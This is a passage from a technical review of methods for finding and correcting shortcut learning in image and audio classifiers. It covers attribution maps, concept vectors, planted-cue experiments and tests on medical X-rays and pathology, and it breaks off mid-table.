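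Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy recovers shortcuts that are already known. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 training and validation pictures, and in one version of each, the cue matched the label in 98 per cent of cases, which left ten exceptions per class. SpRAy separated the groups almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. It did much worse when the cue was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, where only six of the 30 pictures assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. For a hair-colour classifier that relied on gender, SpRAy found no usable groups and often sorted the faces by background colour instead.

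These were hard conditions, with few exceptions to find and a watermark that varied continuously instead of being present or absent. But unlike an auditor, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced their results.

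### Testing for a named concept

An auditor who does have a suspicion can test for it directly. TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for a concept inside the network. The auditor collects pictures with the concept, say a ruler next to a skin lesion, and pictures without it. They run both sets through the network and record the activity *a* of the neurons in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of recordings. The direction *v* perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, which points from "no ruler" to "ruler". The sensitivity of the output *f* to the concept is

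*S* = ∇*f*(*a*) · *v*

which is how fast the output rises when the layer's activity moves a little in the ruler direction. The TCAV score for "melanoma" is the share of melanoma pictures for which *S* is positive.

A linear probe is a simpler test that uses only the classifier. If the classifier can predict from the layer's activity whether a ruler is present, the concept is decodable from that layer, but the network may not use it.

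Suppose a layer has two neurons, *a*₁, which responds to the lesion, and *a*₂, which responds to the ruler, and the output is *a*₁. A probe easily detects the ruler, although the output doesn't depend on it. TCAV correctly gives a sensitivity of zero if it finds the direction *v* = (0, 1), because the gradient is (1, 0). But if most of the ruler pictures show cancers and *a*₂ is noisy, the classifier that TCAV trains to find *v* can predict the ruler better by also using *a*₁. This tilts the direction, for example to (0.6, 0.8), and the sensitivity becomes 0.6, which wrongly suggests that the output depends on the ruler. Delzer and Bender say that the vector usually has to be computed from pictures of a single class, where the lesion can't help to predict the ruler.

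Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, give an example of the gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses. They trained one hair-colour classifier on faces where almost all the blond people were women and almost all the others were men, and another on a much more balanced set. A probe could decode gender from both networks about equally well (AUC 0.98 and 0.97, respectively). Yet the model trained on the more balanced set did far better on its worst group, which suggests that it relied on gender much less.

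### What a network encodes and what it uses

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that probes and concept vectors give wrong results because they test each concept alone. Their method, ICON, analyzes all the concepts together, along with the label. It first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of neurons. It then divides the variation in the layer's activity among the concepts, starting with the strongest, so that a weaker concept is assigned only variation that the stronger ones leave unexplained. The shares, including one for variation that no listed concept explains, add up to 1.

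Rane and colleagues tested this by adding a picture of a microscope lens to melanoma photographs. One model was trained without the lens, so it couldn't have learned to rely on it. When they audited this model on datasets where the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON's share for the lens stayed below 1 per cent in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 per cent of the total for all concepts and classes, because the probe was detecting a pattern in the audit data. In models trained with the lens on up to 90 per cent of melanomas, ICON's share for the lens in the output rose to 43 per cent.

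Comparing layers is probably the most useful part. Both the clean model and a model with the shortcut encoded the lens in their early layers, because it was in the picture. Only the clean model filtered it out before the output.

For the brain scans, the researchers didn't know in advance which concepts the models relied on. One model distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex, while the probe also identified the label itself and several health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the model on data where sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53 per cent. Another model estimated people's age. The probe's top concepts after age were employment status and sex, but follow-up tests that controlled for age found no sign that the estimate depended on either.

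ICON attributes variation shared by several concepts to the strongest one, which reduces false alarms but could presumably also hide a weak shortcut that closely tracks the label. Like probes, it assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly. It also requires someone to list the concepts and label a few hundred cases. About 22 per cent of the variation in the age estimates remained unexplained, which could be due to a missing concept or a nonlinear one, and ICON can't distinguish between the two. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests.

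### Comparing three models

Unlike concept labelling, Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, can be used when nobody knows what the cue looks like. Auditors only need to know which protected attribute might be involved. OSCAR compares three models: the model being audited, a reference model trained for the same task on data balanced by the attribute, and a model trained to predict the attribute itself. For each model, it divides every attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank across all test images.

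If the audited model predicts hair colour from gender, its ranking of regions should resemble that of the gender model. But the two rankings can also be similar because both models, like the reference model, rely on the middle of the picture. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation. It uses linear regression to predict the audited model's ranks from the reference model's, does the same for the gender model's ranks, and correlates the two sets of errors. A high value means that the audited and gender models' rankings are similar in ways that the reference model's ranking doesn't explain. Mapping each region's contribution to the correlation shows where the shortcut may lie.

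With one common network design and a grid of regions, the partial correlation was 0.96 for hair colour and gender in pictures of faces, and about 0.9 for fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays. The setting was extreme, because 99.5 per cent of the training pictures fitted the pattern and little in the training pushed the audited models to learn anything else. The fall in correlation as the researchers added exceptions is more informative. With 40 per cent exceptions, the correlation was negative for the faces and close to zero for the X-rays.

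Achara and colleagues also used the maps to try to improve the models, by turning down the suspect regions inside the network and turning up the others. This raised the hair-colour model's accuracy on its worst group from 21 to 75 per cent, while randomly shifted maps gave no such improvement. On chest X-rays, the gain was only from 26 to 30 per cent, and a second network design got slightly worse. They suspect the method worked less well there because the cues for sex are spread across the whole X-ray and the fluid isn't always in the same place.

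OSCAR requires pictures that line up, such as cropped faces or scans matched to a brain atlas. The auditor has to choose the attribute, find enough balanced data for the reference model, and decide how high a correlation is too high. Averaging over the dataset can also hide a shortcut that affects only some pictures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, a follow-up by Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), therefore computes a contribution map for each picture and groups the maps, much as SpRAy groups attribution maps. It found several patterns in one dataset, with different error rates.

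### Putting the cue into words

After a map marks suspect regions, a person still has to work out what they contain. For sound recordings, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, use language models for much of this work. They cut each clip into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silence random pieces, and observe how the classifier's output changes. They keep the most important tenth of the clip, and six audio-language models describe it. A text model then condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few concepts per class, and a concept counts only if at least three of the six models support it.

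The researchers tested the pipeline on five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips with the accompanying sound and one on clips without it. Four of the five classifiers trained with the accompanying sound had learned a shortcut, because they did significantly worse on clips without it. The classifier for liquids, trained on clips with women speaking, dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 in balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on liquids and on everything else). The classifier for the fifth pair, dogs with clocks, had no such drop.

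The pipeline identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For birds with wind it produced only "Continuous Sound", so a person would have to listen to the clips to identify the wind. It gave no false positives for the planted sounds, since none appeared among the concepts for the classifiers trained without them, and no clock appeared for the dogs. It did list some wrong concepts for the clean applause classifier, "Beep" and "Explosion". The researchers attributed "Explosion" to models misidentifying applause, and "Beep" to music cut off abruptly.

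This approach still starts from individual predictions. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Paduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) presents BEE, which instead examines how training changes a model's weights. BEE trains a single linear layer on top of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pictures and words in the same space, so that a picture of a fire truck lies near the words "fire truck". Each class *k* has a weight vector *w*ₖ, which starts as the embedding of the class's name. During training, it moves towards anything that helps predict the label in this dataset, including shortcuts.

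BEE then compares the trained weights with the embeddings of many candidate concepts, leaving out those that define a class. bit-ml, the researchers' website, gives the score of concept *c* for class *k* as

spur(*k*, *c*) = cos(*w*ₖ, *v*(*c*)) − max cos(*w*ⱼ, *v*(*c*)), with the maximum over all other classes *j*

where *v*(*c*) is the concept's embedding and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose "firefighter" has a similarity of 0.40 with the fire-truck weights and at most 0.15 with any other class. Its score is 0.25, and it goes on the list of suspects. "Street", with 0.30 for fire trucks and 0.29 for ambulances, scores only 0.01.

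Because BEE analyses a model's weights, it doesn't need test pictures on which the shortcut fails, such as fire trucks without firefighters. Some of the concepts it found reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by up to 95 per cent. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports that these concepts also harmed networks trained independently of the embeddings, and concludes that the correlations come from the dataset. BEE can show an auditor which shortcuts a dataset encourages, but the auditor still has to test whether a particular deployed model uses them, for instance by adding the concept to pictures and counting how many answers change. Someone also has to judge whether a concept is irrelevant to the label, such as a firefighter in a picture of a fire truck.

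### Cues that are missing from the picture

Sometimes a model makes a mistake because a cue it relies on is absent. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, a model may misclassify a cow in the desert as a camel. An attribution map of the desert picture can't highlight the missing grass.

Training-data attribution traces a prediction back to the training set by scoring how much each training example influenced it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) use a score based on gradients. For a training picture and a test picture, they compute the direction in which the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on each. Learning from the training picture helps with the test picture if the two directions are similar and hurts if they are opposed.

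This identifies influential training pictures but not which part of each picture matters. Bacha and George compute how the score would change with each pixel of a training picture, which gives an attribution map of that picture for a particular prediction. When one training picture showed both a person and a dog, the person's region mattered most for a test picture labelled "person", and the dog's region for one labelled "dog". They report that the method also exposed small-patch shortcuts that ordinary attribution maps had missed. It still explains one test picture at a time, so the auditor has to choose which predictions to investigate and recognise what the highlighted regions have in common.

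### From finding a shortcut to correcting it

*Reveal to Revise* (2023), also written Reveal2Revise, combines several of these tools into a four-step cycle. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extends the cycle and applies it to skin photographs, pictures of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings.

In the Reveal step, SpRAy or a related method picks out unusual groups of images or unusual concepts inside the network, and medical experts and developers decide which are artefacts. A plaster next to a mole is clearly an artefact, but a network may represent a lesion's colours and natural differences in skin tone together, and then reviewers cannot cleanly separate the artefact from the relevant feature.

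To model the bias, the developers compute a concept vector *v* from the few examples found so far. They then score every other picture by *v* · *a*, which measures its activations *a* in the direction of the artefact. People check the highest-scoring pictures and correct the labels, and the developers recompute *v*. Applying LRP to this score, instead of to the diagnosis, locates the artefact in each picture.

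**Revise.** One option is to remove the artefact's direction from the network's activity. If *v* has length 1 and *z* is the average activity for clean pictures, the corrected activity is

*a*′ = *a* − *v*(*v* · (*a* − *z*))

so that every picture looks average in that one direction. Another is to train the network further with a penalty λ(∇*f*(*a*) · *v*)², the square of the sensitivity that TCAV measures. The removal applies to every class, even one for which the concept is legitimate evidence, whereas the penalty can be limited to particular classes.

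The developers re-evaluate the corrected model on pictures with the artefact added and measure how much attribution still falls on the artefact. If they find another weakness, they repeat the cycle.

Mistakes in the early steps carry over into the correction. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the smile classifier that relied on watermark opacity had an average accuracy of 51 per cent across the four combinations of smile and watermark. The penalty method raised this to 69 per cent with the true watermark labels, but only to 57 per cent with labels from SpRAy. A different method reached 80 per cent without such labels. It generates altered pictures that change the model's answer, has a teacher judge whether the correct answer has changed too, and trains the model on the pictures where it hasn't. The researchers used a second model trained on balanced data as the teacher, but in a real application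 it would be a human expert.

The last step is also hard because held-out pictures usually include very few exceptions to the spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender's validation sets had only two pictures in each of the smallest groups, so one picture could change a group's measured accuracy by 50 percentage points. They found that using these sets to choose the best correction was unreliable.

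## Controlled tests of whether attribution finds shortcuts

It is hard to check whether an attribution map has found a real shortcut in a model trained on ordinary data, because nobody knows in advance which cues the model uses. A map that highlights a watermark can look convincing even if the model ignores the watermark. Several research groups have therefore planted cues themselves. They train some models that rely on the cue and some that don't, then check whether the explanations differ between the two groups.

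### Planting a hospital tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, investigated whether explanations would reveal a shortcut that the person checking the model doesn't know about. In their example, an engineer receives a finished model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its scans.

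They used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In the training pictures of one class, they inserted a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blur over the background. To check that a model had really learned the shortcut, they defined a spurious score. For a cue *c* that goes with class *j*, it is

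*SC* = P(*f*(*x* with *c* added) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j*)

where *f*(*x*) is the class the model chooses for a picture *x* that lacks the cue. Suppose a model assigns 1,000 untagged hand X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and 900 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when somebody pastes in the tag. The spurious score is then 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

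They tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over many noisy copies of a picture) and Guided Backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network). They also tested TCAV and a method that ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction.

Because the researchers had planted the cue, they knew that an ideal map of a spurious model would highlight the cue and nothing else. They compared maps with an index of visual similarity, on which two random images score far below 0.1. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Their main measures were:

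- Known signal (K-SSD): the similarity between a spurious model's map of a picture with the cue and the ideal map. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern (CCM): the similarity between a spurious model's map and a normal model's map of a picture without the cue. A high value is bad, because an auditor who sees only such pictures would notice nothing odd.
- False alarm (FAM): the similarity between the two models' maps of a picture with the cue. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for a spurious one. High values are bad, because the map then suggests a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

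### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

The attribution methods did highlight the tag in spurious models. On hand X-rays, the known-signal measure was between 0.65 and 0.67 for three methods and 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation. Results for the stripes were similar. But the maps of normal models often highlighted the tag too. For Integrated Gradients, the similarity to the ideal map was:

| Task | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
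|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

An auditor could hardly have told the two models apart on the dog pictures. With plain gradients, the normal model's maps were even closer to the ideal (0.76) than the spurious model's (0.71). Guided Backpropagation had the highest known-signal scores but was also the most prone to false alarms.

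The blur was much harder to detect. On hand X-rays, the known-signal measure was only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the researchers knew what to look for. An appendix table lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the exact figures are uncertain. But TCAV also missed the blur, even when the researchers tested for it specifically. Achara and colleagues raise a similar concern about chest X-rays, where people can't see the cues for a patient's sex.

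Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut to an auditor who doesn't know the cue and sees only pictures without it. Their results are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods, the cause-for-concern measure on untagged hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their scale, so the maps of spurious and normal models did differ. But an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and nothing in a map of an untagged picture indicates a tag.

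TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it produced fewer false alarms than the maps. When they supplied only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. Ranking training pictures also worked only when the auditor started from a picture with the cue. A common quality check for such rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the test picture's class. This share was higher when the model was spurious, so the check could give false confidence.

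Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend attribution for confirming a suspicion about a visible cue. The auditor should choose pictures that contain the cue and explain the model's output for the class associated with it. Even then, the false alarms make a positive result uncertain. An auditor who can paste a suspected tag into pictures could compute the spurious score instead of using an attribution map.

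### What 200 people made of the explanations

The similarity index is a stand-in for human judgement, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. Participants saw a dog-breed model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

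| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the spurious model, and it did so only when given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that only TCAV helps, and only for people who know what to look for.

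People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the normal model, with or without the warning. Without explanations, the median was never lower for the spurious model. The warned TCAV group gave both models lower ratings, also with a one-point gap between them. The maps therefore seem to have had some effect, but a rating of 3 would not keep a faulty model out of use. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and only 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners in the field.

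### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of explanation. To show this, they made an "explanation" of pure noise. On simple pictures of shapes, it scored 0.97 on the known-signal measure, where a perfect explanation scored 1.00.

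Their alternative replaces the human observer with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier to recognise which kind of model an explanation came from, using labelled explanations from 70 models of each kind. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

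The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier were ideal, its average error in bits (its cross-entropy loss) would be

loss = 1 − *D*

where *D*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. Real classifiers fell too far short of the ideal for this, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

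The planted cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture. On two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, the scores covered these ranges:

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

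All of these are above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98 per cent accurate even with maps of pictures that lacked the cue and were not from the class associated with it. According to Cardozo and colleagues, these maps contain no obvious sign that a person could use.

This is consistent with the study with 200 people, because explanations can contain information about a shortcut in a form that nobody notices. Delzer and Bender observed something similar when they clustered attribution maps with SpRAy. Some maps of poor visual quality gave excellent clusters, while maps that looked sensible to a person didn't always give useful ones.

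An auditor might struggle to use this information, because the classifier needed explanations from 140 models whose status the researchers already knew, all trained on the same task with the same cue. An auditor who could build such a collection would already know what to look for. The classifier was also nearly perfect on unrelated pictures, so it may have detected a general trace that training on altered pictures leaves in a network. Such a trace would identify the model as spurious without showing what the shortcut is.

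### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment may have occurred simply because tags and stripes stand out. Clark and colleagues tested this idea in February 2026. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had one, so the watermark contained no information about the animal. The last version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained networks on five random splits of the data, with five different starting points per split.

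The models trained on confounded data learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same 80–20 pattern, 0.79 on balanced pictures and 0.86 on pictures without watermarks. The models trained on balanced data had an AUC close to 0.89 on all three sets.

The researchers then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed attribution maps for all the models. They measured the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area, divided by the average importance of all pixels in the picture:

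*RIW* = (mean of |φᵢ| over the watermark's pixels) / (mean of |φᵢ| over all pixels)

A value of 1 means that the area gets no special attention, and 2 means that its pixels get twice the average. If maps reveal what a model has learned, this value should be high for the confounded models and clearly lower for the others. For Integrated Gradients on dog pictures, the averages were:

| Model trained on | Watermark present | Watermark absent |
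|---|---|---|
| Confounded pictures | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| Balanced pictures | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| Pictures without watermarks | 2.31 | 1.20 |

The models trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most importance. An edge-detection filter, which uses no model, gave 1.58 with the watermark and 1.05 without it.

Clark and colleagues summarised the results with R², the share of the variation in importance that a factor explains. Across all the models, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation, depending on the attribution method. Whether the model was trained on the confounded or the balanced version of the data explained only 2 or 3 per cent. Suppression can't account for this pattern, because the models trained without watermarks could not have learned to subtract them.

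They then reversed how brightness was encoded, giving dark pixels high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures looked the same, and newly trained models performed equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced models, which makes sense because its baseline of zero tends to give pixels with high values high scores. Another version of LRP and an older method, Deconvolution, still gave more importance to the watermark.

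### How far the watermark result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that researchers should re-examine earlier successes of attribution. Brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from their surroundings, so a map that highlights them may look right for the wrong reason. The same applies to the watermark on Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse photographs. The proof that the shortcut was real came from the edited pictures rather than the map.

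The watermark may have been too weak a shortcut. The confounded models still recognised animals fairly well without its help, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' spurious models changed their answer at least 85 per cent of the time. Clark and colleagues' second experiment partly addresses this objection. They trained models to distinguish animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. These models depended much more on the shortcut, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer matched the label. For every method except Deconvolution, the importance of brightness still followed the brightness of the test picture, largely regardless of the model's training. However, Clark and colleagues report no R² values for this experiment.

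Using absolute values is a more serious limitation. It treats evidence for "dog" and evidence against "dog" as the same, which may discard the information an auditor needs. In a confounded model the watermark should count towards "dog", but in a balanced model there is no reason for it to favour either animal consistently. Delzer and Bender show signed maps of a smile classifier that had learned to rely on a bold watermark, which counted in favour of "smiling" and against "not smiling". Clark and colleagues' main results don't rule out that signed maps would separate the models better.

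Their experiments also cover only five methods, with default settings, on one type of small network. None of the five works by removing parts of the input, as LIME does, so the results have little bearing on the message headers that LIME found in the newsgroup classifier. Adebayo and colleagues cite a text experiment by Bastings and colleagues in which how well attribution worked depended on the task and the type of shortcut.

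The difference between confounded and balanced models was small but statistically significant for every method, so the maps contain a little information about what a model has learned. To use it, an auditor would need a comparison model trained on balanced data, which Achara and colleagues' method OSCAR includes. A fixed threshold would not work, because the models that had never seen a watermark would exceed it first.

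Two other experiments varied the strength of the shortcut and got more encouraging results. Bacha and George added a patch associated with the label "dog" to small training photographs, then added the same patch to test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the models mistook more of the ships for dogs, and a growing share of the most important pixels in the influential training pictures lay inside the patch. Part of that growth may have occurred simply because a more common patch is more likely to appear in any training picture the method selects.

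*Hide and Seek* (2026) presents a concept-based method and tests it on models trained with four rates of a planted shortcut. As the rate rose, the models did worse on clean pictures, and the method assigned less importance to the real concepts in them. The correlation between accuracy and importance was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. This suggests that some explanations track a model's growing reliance on a shortcut. But the test compared a series of models, and a single score for a single model would be much harder to interpret.

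In all these experiments, the people who trained the models wanted to know whether attribution finds shortcuts. But an audited party may be able to make a model's explanations show no sign of a shortcut, and both Adebayo and colleagues and Clark and colleagues note that explanations can be manipulated.

### Correcting models with explanations

Explanation methods have worked better for repairing shortcuts than for discovering them. In April 2026 Delzer and Bender compared three corrections based on explanations with two that don't use them. One explanation-based method removes a concept's direction from the network's activity, another penalises sensitivity to the concept, and the third retrains the network on altered pictures that a teacher has checked. Of the methods that don't use explanations, Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers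 of every combination of label and cue. Group DRO trains the whole network but gives more weight to the combinations with the largest errors.

The researchers tried all five methods on nine biased models and measured average accuracy across the combinations of label and cue. An explanation-based method was best for eight of the nine models, and the one that used altered pictures was best for six. For a hair-colour classifier that relied on gender, altering pictures raised accuracy from 76 to 87 per cent, while the two alternatives reached 77. The ninth model detected cancer in tissue samples and relied on the colour cast of each hospital's images. Altered pictures brought no improvement for this model, and Deep Feature Reweighting was best, raising accuracy from 75 to 82 per cent.

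The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the alternatives to the most successful method. Deep Feature Reweighting works best with images that were not used to train the model, but the researchers gave it none so that all five methods would have the same data. In eight of the nine cases, it had only 32 training images, most of which the model already classified correctly. Group DRO normally trains a model from scratch, but here it was used to correct one that was already trained. The most successful method also used a teacher model trained on balanced data.

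These results don't show that attribution maps can find shortcuts. Delzer and Bender already knew what each shortcut was, and the three successful methods use altered pictures or concept directions, not maps. The researchers used maps only in SpRAy, to work out which pictures contained the cue, and this gave usable labels in just five of the nine cases.

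## Confirming a suspected shortcut by altering inputs and splitting data

An attribution map that highlights a text marker on an X-ray is reason to suspect a shortcut, but doesn't confirm it. Four common checks are to add or remove the marker and watch the output, test the model on data from another source, compare its performance among cases that all have the marker or all lack it, or retrain it on data in which the marker predicts the label more or less strongly. The first three require only query access and suitable cases, but retraining also requires the training data and usually the developer's cooperation.

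### Testing on data from another hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected shortcuts because many of these networks were trained on data in which all the COVID-19 X-rays came from one source and all the others from another. In such data, any systematic difference between the two sources matches the label perfectly.

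They trained their own networks in the same way. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. The networks did well on held-out X-rays from these two sources but lost half of their predictive performance (presumably half of the AUC above 0.5) on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

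A drop like this can have other causes. X-rays in publications probably show unusually clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and simpler models did no better. Networks trained on the Spanish data also failed on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish X-rays came from the same region.

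A good result on outside data can also be misleading, because some shortcuts work on both the original and the outside data. If men have COVID-19 more often than women at both hospitals, a network that recognises sex will keep some of the accuracy it gains from doing so. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise patients' sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, about as well on outside images. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, such models were probably used rarely or never in clinical practice.

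A useful comparison for a model is a ranking based only on each hospital's base rate. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes a pneumonia model trained on data from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 on the first test.

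*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 in the worst cases. But Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found much smaller changes for two networks trained on American data. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on images from Hanoi, which had cleaner labels. The threshold above which the network reports a finding did fail. At Stanford, the network caught less than 1 per cent of oedema cases, down from 42 per cent, although it still ranked patients well. An auditor who saw only the missed cases could mistake a badly placed threshold for a shortcut.

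Attribution maps didn't help identify individual errors in this study. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence. For both networks and all three sites, they ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 in the detector's AUC.

### Changing the cue

DeGrave and colleagues used attribution maps to decide which cues to test. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the image edges and the laterality markers, letters that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between sources.

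The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray, dividing the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the odds by about a million. Because any pasted patch might disturb a network, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's log odds by more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's log odds by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where positive X-rays tended to show them, raised the log odds by 6.57.

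These paired tests give strong evidence that the network responds to the marker in these pictures, but they don't show how often the marker decides the answer. Measuring that requires many edited pictures, as in the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used. Steinmann and colleagues add that someone who knows the field usually has to work out which cue to alter.

Some cues are too spread out across an image to cut and paste. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed markers and image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to their new class, but so much changed at once that we can't tell from this result alone which cue was responsible.

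Newer editing models follow written instructions, such as adding oedema to a scan, but may also change other things. Min, You and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, checked whether a classifier could still recognise patients' race after an edit. The classifier's AUC was 0.996 on real X-rays, about 0.80 on images from two earlier editors, and 0.977 on images from their own editor, which confines changes to selected regions. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edit can also alter another finding or move a support device. If the prediction changes after such an edit, the auditor doesn't know which alteration was responsible. Even an edit that changes only the intended feature can produce an image unlike anything in the training data, and the network may be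 reacting to that.

### Splitting the cases by the cue

Stratification tests for a shortcut using real cases instead of artificial images. The auditor groups the cases by the suspected cue and measures performance within each group, where the cue can no longer help the model because it is the same for every case.

Dawood and colleagues did this for cancer biomarkers in a study published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. A biomarker here is a molecular feature of a tumour, such as a mutation in a particular gene, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Doctors normally need a molecular test to find it, but many researchers have trained networks to predict biomarkers from ordinary microscope slides. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes the result as a warning that these networks may instead recognise something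 that tends to accompany the biomarker.

The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026) reports on a study of 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The researchers found that many biomarkers occurred together or excluded one another, and that accuracy often dropped substantially when they split patients by a related biomarker, by tumour grade (how abnormal the tissue looks to a pathologist) or by the total number of mutations.

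One of the biomarkers was a mutation in the gene BRAF in colorectal cancer. It often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the tumour can't repair certain copying errors in its DNA. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 tumours divide as follows:

| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
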